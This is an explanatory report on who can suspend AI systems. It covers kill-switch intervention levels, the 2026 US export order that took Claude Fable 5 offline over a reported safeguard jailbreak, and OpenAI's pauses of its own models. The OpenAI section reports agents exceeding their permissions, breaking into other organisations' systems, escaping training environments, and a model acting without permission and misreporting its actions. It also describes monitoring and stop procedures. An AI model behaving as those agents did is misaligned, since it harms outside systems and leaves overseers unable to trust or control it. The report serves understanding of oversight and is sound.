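# Who decides to switch off an AI system that people rely on: developers, regulators, governments, courts and users

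## What suspending an AI system means and who can do it

Suspending an AI system means making it temporarily unavailable to some or all of its users. The company that built the system can do this, and so can an organisation that has built it into its own service. Regulators, ministers and judges can order either of them to do so. On 12 June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to cut off every foreign national's access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

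Politicians and journalists often call the means of suspension a "kill switch". Refineries and chemical plants have had emergency systems of this kind for decades, which halt a process when conditions become hazardous. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, says in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026) that a factory has one big switch for all its machines, while for AI the idea is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality". An AI service has no single place for such a switch, because several companies each run part of it.

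### How a model reaches the people who use it

An AI model is a very large file of numbers called the model weights. The company that trains the model, called the developer, sets these numbers. Once training is finished, any computer with enough of the right chips can load the file and use it to answer requests. Many developers keep the file to themselves, run it on servers and sell access. People call this a hosted model.

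A clinic might use AI to draft letters to patients. A nurse, the end user, types notes into the clinic's records program, which a software company sells with an AI model built in. The software company and the clinic are both deployers, meaning organisations that use an AI system in their own work or build it into a service. The program sends the notes to a cloud host such as Amazon, which owns the data centres, through an application programming interface (API), a channel by which one program makes requests of another. The host runs the model and returns the draft. The model's developer may never see the request, and the nurse may not know whose model wrote the letter. In other cases, one company fills several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, trains its GPT models and also offers ChatGPT directly to the public.

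Businesses have also begun to use agents, AI systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, such as reading an invoice and then paying it. An agent needs more software around the model. This software, called a harness, passes instructions to the model and carries out the actions it selects.

### The levels at which a stop is possible

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls each place where somebody could interrupt an AI system an "intervention level". Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have the technical control to carry out a stop. An owner need not be the developer. Owners can act narrowly or broadly at the same level, and broader actions are likely to disrupt more unrelated work.

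A developer or cloud host can suspend a model by refusing all requests to it, which makes every product that depends on it fail at once. The same company can instead close one customer's account, or block requests from one internet address, without affecting anyone else. Deployers can suspend smaller parts of a system. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* (2026), Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommended giving each agent its own identity on the cloud platform, so that the customer can revoke one agent's access and leave the others running. In the clinic's case, the software company could also switch off letter-drafting and leave patient records working. IT Brew noted that it is an open question whether that choice belongs to the software vendor or the customer's head of IT.

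An AI system can also be stopped through the hardware it runs on. A data-centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole site. "You literally unplug a cable," Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, told Hall. Nitzberg suggested building a keep-alive signal into each data-centre chip, so that the chip stops working when a regular message from the authorities fails to arrive. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists other controls for data centres, including chip kill switches, limits on the connections between chips, and checks on what kind of work a site is doing. Hardware controls can stop a model no matter who is running it, but shutting down a data centre may also cut off thousands of customers who have nothing to do with the incident.

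The level that can act usefully depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the company selling access can block them. If an agent has got out of its test environment without its operator noticing, Feldgoise and colleagues expect that several owners may have to act together. Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* (2026), an opinion piece, describes a hypothetical agent that has already sent a payment instruction to another system. Halting the agent may not cancel the payment, and somebody still has to find out whether the money moved. For similar reasons, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations in August 2026 to be ready to stop an agent's processes, cut its network access and cut its links to the servers running its model.

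### Who can act and who may give the order

The body with legal authority to suspend an AI system often cannot switch it off directly. The Commerce Department had no means of turning off Fable 5, so it had to write to Anthropic. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would keep this division. According to TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the bill would require developers to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use that ability.

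The people best placed to judge the danger may not work for the body that can restrict the system. In the US government, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests advanced models under agreements with developers but has no authority to restrict them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control office, can restrict them, but evaluating models is not its main job. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that the Bureau be able to enforce a restriction only on the basis of a written finding from the Center.

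Feldgoise and colleagues list the main things an official needs to find out before stopping a system: where the incident comes from, which intervention would halt it with the least disruption, who owns the mechanism and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. Finding this out is slow when the host, the deployer and the developer are three companies, perhaps in three countries.

A European hospital that depends on an American model controls neither the servers nor the law that governs them. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology sovereignty, said in June 2026 that one aim of its new proposals was to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems (Chavez, 2026, *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*). American lawmakers have meanwhile proposed creating such switches. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone,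 Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objected that it remains unclear who would use them, what would be switched off and when that would be justified.

### Copies that nobody can call back

Suspending access through a model service works only when the developer or a host runs the model. Some developers, including several in China, publish their model weights for anyone to download. A downloaded copy runs on the user's machine without contacting the developer's servers, so the developer cannot stop it by closing an account. The developer can remove the file from its website, but existing copies still work, and their holders can share them.

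The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) treats shutdown authority as a commercial matter. The think tank argues that foreign buyers learned from the June order that Washington can cut off American AI without warning, which helps Chinese developers whose open models "no U.S. authority can recall". Users of such models are protected from a mistaken shutdown, but there is also no remedy if a model turns out to be dangerous.

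Hardware controls could make downloaded models easier to stop, since the models still need chips to run. But Nitzberg's keep-alive signal is a suggestion, and it would not affect chips that lack it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* proposes that authorities use computing capacity to decide which data centres to monitor, so copies on smaller machines could escape notice. Vermeer called a global stop "an almost impossible thing to do". A partial stop is easier because many people use open models through cloud hosts, which can drop them like any other model.

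### Restricting, suspending, withdrawing and recalling

Restricting an AI system leaves it running, but with fewer functions, slower service, or conditions on its use. Suspending it makes it unavailable to some or all users for a time. For example, an order to shut out foreign nationals suspends the system for them even if everyone else keeps access.

The AI Act, the EU's main AI regulation, takes the terms "withdrawal" and "recall" from EU product law and applies them to AI systems. Withdrawal stops further supply, as when shops stop selling a faulty toaster. Recall takes back the products people already have, or puts them out of service. A developer that hosts a model on its own servers could withdraw it by closing it to new customers and recall it by cutting off existing ones. If people have downloaded the model's weights, the developer can stop supplying them but cannot recall those copies.

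### Two ways of being wrong

Whoever decides usually has to do so before the facts are in. Two mistakes are possible, and they hurt different people.

| Mistake | What happens | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded stop | The decider suspends a system that was safe enough to run | End users and deployers, who lose the service; the developer, which loses revenue and perhaps customers |
| Missed stop | The decider leaves running a system that should have been suspended | Anyone the system harms, including people who never used it |

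An unneeded stop causes complaints and cancelled work within hours. Proving afterwards that the stop was unneeded is much harder, because nobody can observe what the system would have done if it had kept running.

As a simple rule, suspending an AI system is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability that the system, left running, will cause a harm that stopping it would prevent, *H* is the size of that harm and *C* is the cost of stopping. Suppose, with invented figures, that stopping costs $10 million and would prevent a harm of $1 billion. Suspension is then worthwhile if *p* is above 1 per cent. If users come to depend on the system so heavily that stopping it costs $50 million, the threshold rises to 5 per cent, and a 3 per cent probability of harm no longer justifies a shutdown. Wider use can also raise *H*, because a faulty system then affects more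 people, so greater reliance is not always a reason to leave a system on. A short suspension may be worth more than the rule implies, because it gives time to find out what *p* is.

### How far firms rely on AI

The best figures on AI use by US businesses come from a Census Bureau survey that asks them every two weeks whether they have used AI in any business function. In the round that ended on 3 May 2026, 19.8 per cent said yes, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share was 39.7 per cent in the information sector, 33.9 per cent in finance and insurance and around 14 per cent in retail. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026) shows the national figure rising from 17.3 per cent in November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, when the figure for health care and social assistance was 27.6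 per cent. The Bureau then changed the question to ask about "Super Intelligence", after an executive order, so later figures may not be comparable.

Large firms use AI most. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six rounds of the survey up to October and found that 40.7 per cent of firms with 250 or more employees used AI. Counting firms equally therefore understates how many workers a suspension could affect. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a study of the same survey, found that 18 per cent of firms used AI around the turn of the year, but 32 per cent when it weighted firms by number of employees.

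Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40 per cent of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue were scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22 per cent. Nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular AI use, far above the Census share, so the sample probably leans towards firms keen on AI. The rise among large firms is therefore more informative than the 40 per cent figure itself.

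A firm can use AI without depending on it. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. Some 69 per cent of the firms used AI, but executives' own use averaged only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. For many of these firms, a week without AI would probably be only a nuisance. But 78 per cent of small businesses using AI said that limiting access would slow their growth, according to figures from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reproduced in Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses*. That figure reflects owners' expectations rather than the effects of an actual interruption.

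Serious disruption is therefore likely to fall on a minority of firms that have built AI into their operations. An office where staff ask a chatbot for help can go back to working without it, but a firm whose agents handle invoices may have moved its clerks to other work, and it has to sort out whatever the agents left half done. Such firms can prepare by splitting work between suppliers or keeping a spare system. The Center for Data Innovation expects prudent buyers to do this after the June order, and regards the expense as a tax on productivity.

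### Four questions to ask of any suspension

1. What does the decider stand to gain or lose? Vermeer told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned" for a company to use a kill switch even where building one is trivial, because shutting down has competitive and operational costs. A regulator has the opposite problem: it may take the blame for a missed stop and bear little of the cost of an unneeded one.

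2. How fast can the decider stop the system, and how fast can it start it again? Cutting power takes minutes, while establishing what went wrong can take weeks. The time to restart matters because the cost of an unneeded stop grows every day that it lasts.

3. Who authorised the decider, and who can review the decision? The authority may come from ownership, a contract, a statute or a court. Review is how a mistaken stop gets corrected, if the reviewer acts before the damage is done.

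4. Who pays for the interruption? The clinic took no part in the decision, and neither did the nurse or her patients. Whether anyone owes them compensation is a separate matter from whether the stop was right.

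## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June it switched both off for all users worldwide because the US Commerce Department had forbidden it to serve foreign nationals. Fable 5 came back online on 1 July. The US government had already used export controls to block sales of AI chips to China, but according to Rozenshtein it had never enforced them to control access to an AI model.

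### From launch to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 was the version for the general public, with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. The safeguards mattered because the model is very good at finding security flaws in software and writing code that exploits them. Less than three months earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic had thought a model of this class too disruptive for anyone but a handful of organisations.

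Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each conversation and block anything that looks like help with a cyberattack. Anthropic had said at launch that people would probably find jailbreaks, or ways around such safeguards, eventually. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped it attack the safeguards for thousands of hours before release. None of them found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once.

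According to people close to Anthropic, the government knew the launch was coming. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source who said the company had warned officials of the date several times and they did not object. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the release.

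On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report in which its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours early on Friday trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. At 1 pm, according to an Anthropic source, the government called to say the company had 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, but gave no details. The Commerce letter arrived at 5:21 pm, and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm.

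Axios reported the 90 minutes as part of the phone call, though some later accounts place them in the letter. No one has identified any legal force behind the call. The letter took effect immediately.

Anthropic's technical staff began talks with officials immediately and met them almost every day. On 15 June they met Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, at the Commerce Department. On 26 June Commerce allowed a list of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to the public the next day.

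### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

Under the export rules, a "foreign person" is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. The order therefore covered a Canadian in Toronto, a French engineer on a work visa in California, and many of Anthropic's researchers.

Anthropic already blocked access from inside China, which a company can do roughly by checking where a request comes from. But a request doesn't show the user's citizenship, and one that comes through a deployer reveals even less about the end user. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Serving the wrong person could bring criminal and civil penalties, so it blocked everyone from using Fable 5 but kept its other models available.

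Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted the model taken offline for everyone, and chose export controls knowing that Anthropic could comply only by revoking all access. The events of that Friday support much of this reading, because officials asked Anthropic to take the model down altogether before they wrote to it about foreigners' access. Export law gives Commerce no obvious authority over Americans in the US using an American company's service, so the order seems to have achieved indirectly what Commerce could not have ordered outright.

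A company could avoid this problem by checking every user's nationality in advance, but it would have to collect identity documents from a very large number of people, including its business customers' staff, to prepare for an order that might never come.

### The export rules behind the letter

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern what people in the United States may send abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use something. Exporters need a licence for some items and destinations.

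BIS normally changes its licence requirements by publishing a rule, often after a period for public comment. It can also send one company an "is informed" letter, telling it that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The letter is confidential and takes effect immediately. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that, unlike licence applications, such letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. S&P Global (2026) reported from the hearing that no interagency review took place in this case.

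Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, signed the letter to Anthropic and relied on two provisions.

The first is 15 C.F.R. 744.22, a regulation about military intelligence. Paragraph (b) lets BIS require a licence where there is "an unacceptable risk" that an item will reach a military-intelligence use or user in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or a further group of countries that includes Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. Such users include Russia's GRU. Anthropic could apply for licences through BIS's online portal, but BIS reviews applications under this section with a presumption of denial, so refusal was likely.

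Lutnick's order went far beyond those countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the fear of foreign military use a factual basis, but calls it unprecedented to require a licence for every foreign person in the world on that ground. A defender of the order could answer that intelligence services use front companies and borrowed accounts in friendly countries, so a list of hostile states would not keep them out. Lutnick did not make that argument to Anthropic. He named a type of risk, but Bloomberg, which saw a copy of his letter, reported that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary (*Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, News Times, 2026).

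The second provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), requires the Secretary to control "emerging and foundational technologies". The text on GovInfo expressly allows interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", which describes the June letter well. But the power applies to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which calls for an interagency process and a notice and comment period. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask whether he had followed the required process and, if not, on what basis he had bypassed it. They gave him until 26 June to reply (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the power before.

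### Is using a hosted model an export?

A licence requirement applies only when somebody exports something. Under the rules, sending an item out of the country is an export. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export", which counts as an export to that person's home country. For example, if a Chinese engineer reads controlled blueprints in Texas, the blueprints count as exported to China.

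Commerce's legal case is strongest for Anthropic's own foreign staff. A foreign researcher who works directly with the model weights has access to the technology itself, which is probably a release, according to both Rozenshtein and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* However, a control on weights would not cover ordinary users of a hosted model, because the weights never leave the servers.

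Two arguments could support treating ordinary use of a model as an export. The first concerns distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this to Claude, so Commerce can argue that access lets a foreigner extract part of the model's ability. The second, which Rozenshtein raised, concerns single answers. If the EAR controls certain equipment and software for cyberattacks, an answer with the information needed to develop them might count as "technology", and the user plainly receives it.

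The Harvard Law Review essay finds both arguments weak. BIS explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. The rules also leave object code, the machine-readable form of a program, out of the deemed-export definition, even though a determined engineer can work back from it to the source code. Distillation looks similar, because it is laborious and imperfect, and for most users it is only a possibility. On single answers, Lutnick applied the licence requirement to the models by name and did not say which controlled items their answers would help anyone build.

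Past practice supports the same conclusion. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the cloud, without receiving the code or technology, is not an export. According to Mayer Brown, industry has relied widely on these opinions, and BIS still had them on its website at the end of June. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now. That inference isn't conclusive, since legislators also pass laws to confirm a power that already exists. The advisory opinions also dealt with ordinary software, years before a hosted program could write working attack code on request.

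Commerce's claim over ordinary users, who were nearly all of the people the order cut off, still looks doubtful under the law as written. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on 15 June, before the letter's text was public, but lawyers who had the text have been more sceptical. A customer with employees in Canada has asked a federal court to decide the question.

### Two accounts of the evidence

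David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and former White House AI czar, gave the fullest public version of the government's case in a post on X on 13 June. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports the post in detail. Sacks presented his account as what he believed to be true after talking to people inside and outside government, so it is partly second-hand. Anthropic gave its version on the night of the order and expanded it on 30 June.

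| Point in dispute | Sacks | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the bypass opened | The guardrails between the consumer model and Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities, which made it serious by definition | A narrow gap that led to a few minor, already known flaws, and to nothing that only Mythos could do |
| What officials asked for | Anthropic should fix the bypass or withdraw the model | Anthropic should take the models down, with no details of the threat |
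| How Anthropic responded | Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, and put a consumer product ahead of safety | It explained that other public models could do the same and that its safeguards had not failed |
| Why the order followed | The administration acted reluctantly, after the refusal | The government misunderstood the finding |

Anthropic has the better evidence on what Amazon's researchers found. It reran the report's tasks on other models, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case the researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. At least eight other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do this too. If that is right, the bypass gave an intelligence service nothing it could not already get from other models.

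Anthropic ran those tests itself, and its first statement did not mention the exploit code. But outsiders broadly agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report that Anthropic had shared with her and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She said the researchers had asked the kind of question that people defending a system ask every day. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

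The government's worry went beyond the flaws in the report. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because none passed the bar Mythos had set. On this view, it hardly matters that GPT-5.5 could repeat the demonstration, because Fable 5 had a far stronger model behind its filters, and a way past them for a harmless task might, with more work, become a way past them for a dangerous one. Anthropic says it planned for this by setting the classifiers to block many harmless requests as a margin, so that a small breach would reach only harmless material, and by keeping customer data for 30 days to catch anyone who got further. A demonstration on easy cases cannot settle the main question, which is whether that margin would have held against a well-funded attacker.

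The charge that Anthropic refused is harder to judge. Both sides agree that before the letter, officials asked Anthropic to act and Anthropic kept the model running. Sacks says Anthropic had a choice between fixing the fault and withdrawing the model. But Anthropic didn't announce a fix until 30 June, so it probably could have met a 90-minute deadline only by withdrawing the model.

Officials did not publish an assessment that would help to decide any of this, and they gave more than one reason for the order. A source told Semafor that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this during the talks about the jailbreak. When a member of Congress asked Kessler in July whether a call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted the order, he said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of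 the risks. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), elsewhere in the department, but did not say what CAISI had found before 12 June.

### Amazon's part

Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, supplies much of its computing power and sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. Amazon was also the source of the warning, Axios reported, and Anthropic later confirmed this by naming Amazon's researchers. A person close to the White House told Semafor that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had been in touch with the administration about it. Amazon has said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss those conversations.

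Amazon had invested in Anthropic and stood to lose money by reporting a fault in Fable 5, which makes its warning more credible. But it also had reason to be cautious, since a wave of cyberattacks would hurt a cloud company with so many public and private customers. If Amazon had dropped Fable 5 from its own cloud, the model would still have been available from Anthropic directly and through Google and Microsoft. Going to the government was the only way to stop it everywhere.

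Anthropic and Amazon worked through the report together after the shutdown and had no public dispute. Amazon then joined Anthropic, Microsoft and Google in drafting a common way to score how serious a jailbreak is.

### How the order ended

Lutnick first relaxed the order in a letter on 26 June, but Fable 5 stayed offline. The letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let Anthropic give Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations on an attached list and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Lutnick kept the right to change it "at any time".

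Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first. Commerce could name everyone who would have access to it, but could not do that for a product open to the public.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) sets out the three commitments by Anthropic listed in Lutnick's letter: to detect and deal with security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols and standards for present and future releases, and to tell the government about malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. On X he wrote that the department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". An executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any mandatory government licensing of AI models.

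Anthropic described its side more fully in its post of the same day:

- It had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases.
- Before releasing models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give government testers early access to the models and their safeguards.
- It will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, and show them its threat reports before publication.
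- It will set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a shared voluntary standard for the industry.

According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that was already true of the old ones, it is hard to see what risk the shutdown removed. The new classifier also stops more harmless requests during routine coding and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

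Neither side has said how much of this Commerce required and how much Anthropic offered. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported on the day they were lifted that it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials. Two weeks earlier, a source familiar with the administration's thinking had told Axios that the answer might be an "attitude fix", after which everyone would feel "safe, secure and happy" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

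### The order as an emergency power

Fable 5 went offline about a day after Amazon's call and less than five hours after the letter. Access returned after 14 days for the organisations on Lutnick's list and after 19 days for the public. There was no published standard for when a model is too dangerous. Anthropic had no hearing and saw no written evidence beforehand, and it got the model back by negotiating with the department that had stopped it. Spencer Fane points out that the letter lifting the controls sets no criteria for reimposing them and does not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

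There is a real case for what Commerce did. At least six companies, including Amazon, had called senior officials about the model, and that spring Anthropic itself had thought models of this class too disruptive for general release. If the warning was right, the harm could not be undone, because nobody can take back attack code or a distilled copy of a model. Officials had tried asking before they issued the order. Anthropic was badly placed to judge its own case, because its flagship product was three days old and, as Bove reports, it was preparing to sell shares to the public. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. A pause for that purpose is easier to justify than an indefinite ban. No law gave anyone a better tool. Amodei himself had argued days before that the government should be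 able to block a model that third-party assessment shows to be too risky, so long as there was protection against arbitrary decisions.

This supports a suspension of a few days better than one of nearly three weeks. On 12 June nobody in government could have known how far the bypass went, so a short suspension to find out was reasonable. By the following week CAISI and Anthropic could both test it, and other models had been shown to do the same work. The expected benefit of keeping Fable 5 off had fallen, while hundreds of millions of people, by Anthropic's count, were still without it. A rule that the order lapses after, say, seven days unless the department publishes a finding would have let the government act just as quickly but required it to review the case before extending the suspension.

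The lack of a standard also left the motive for the order open to doubt. Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon over a separate blacklisting, and Pete Hegseth, the Defense Secretary, publicly celebrated the export order. Sacks insisted that the two matters were unconnected. He may be right, but outsiders can't check because the department that issued the order published neither its test nor its evidence.

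On 26 June OpenAI released its next models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and called this a short-term step. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route in the June executive order.

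## OpenAI's pauses of its own models

Between July and September 2026 OpenAI repeatedly stopped work on its own AI models without any government order. It paused training, cut off its staff's access to one model and cancelled the release of another. Most of these decisions were responses to incidents in which AI agents had gone beyond what OpenAI had asked or allowed them to do, and some had got into other organisations' computer systems. Anthropic also paused some of its work that summer, although in February it had dropped a written pledge to pause.

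### What OpenAI stopped and for how long

Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets a higher score for results the developer wants. Models often run code or use online tools at this stage, so they can do damage long before any customer sees them.

| What OpenAI stopped | When | Reason | How it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff access to an internal model for long tasks | Disclosed 20 July | Failures that earlier tests had missed | Limited access restored before the disclosure |
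| Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | July | An attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face | Restored one by one under tighter controls |
| RL training of the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, disclosed 18 August | The same attack | Resumed |
| The largest planned RL run | Held until 28 August | The same attack, and a need for more evidence of safe behaviour | Restarted |
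| Work on the Astra model that missed new security requirements | From 7 August | Signs of very strong hacking ability | GPT-6 Astra released on 3 September |
| Training, testing and internal tool use of the most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A model in training reached the internet | Resumed, with no live internet access in training |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Announced 28 September | Poor results in safety tests | Scrapped; GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |

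A developer may need to use a system before it can judge it, as OpenAI did with its model for long tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), its existing tests had missed failures that appeared when staff used the model. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and began monitoring whole sequences of the model's actions. It then restored access for some staff, who could see and control more of what the model was doing.

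After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped a much wider range of work. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then checked each research workload separately, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). When it published that account on 18 August, the two-week halt to RL training was over, but the largest run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August and was still holding back some small experiments on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

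Separately, OpenAI said on 7 August that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target given only a general goal. OpenAI voluntarily told the administration that it would delay the release, a White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

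By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, and it released the model two days later. The danger rating had gone up during the pause, so the case for release rested on new safeguards. OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse more hacking requests, added monitoring that could halt its actions, and limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap".

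The September pause came less than four weeks after the large run restarted. The model that reached the internet may not have come from that run. But OpenAI had restarted training believing that its research environments were secure enough, and at least one was not. Before resuming on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of the repaired environments. They found several ways out, which OpenAI then closed, as ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported.

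The public learned late that this pause had started and that it had ended. The Associated Press reported that the halt came hours after a disclosure on Friday 25 September about agents on federal websites, in a story the Los Angeles Times ran as *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). OpenAI later said the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, which means it began on 20 September, the day of the internet incident. It announced the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

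OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October, but the model never reached customers. In tests it sometimes went ahead without the user's permission and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor. Astra was also more persistent with hard tasks, which is much of what a customer wants from an agent. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Customers kept the older model and waited about seven weeks for a better one.

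### How an alarm becomes a stop inside OpenAI

OpenAI's August post set out a rule for research runs. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything worrying to stronger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting a problem. If a model has probably breached a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

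Under this rule, anyone who wants the run to continue has to prove that it is safe. That is sensible for research, because stopping a run by mistake wastes some computing time, while failing to stop an unsafe one may put other people's systems at risk. The rule also gives the staff on duty a reason to act without waiting for an executive.

On 20 September the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If the teams received the highest level of alert, they took far longer than the rule allows. OpenAI has since built a "control room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop instruction, without relying on each team to build its own switch, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Someone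 still has to give that instruction, and much of the delay in September may have happened before anyone did.

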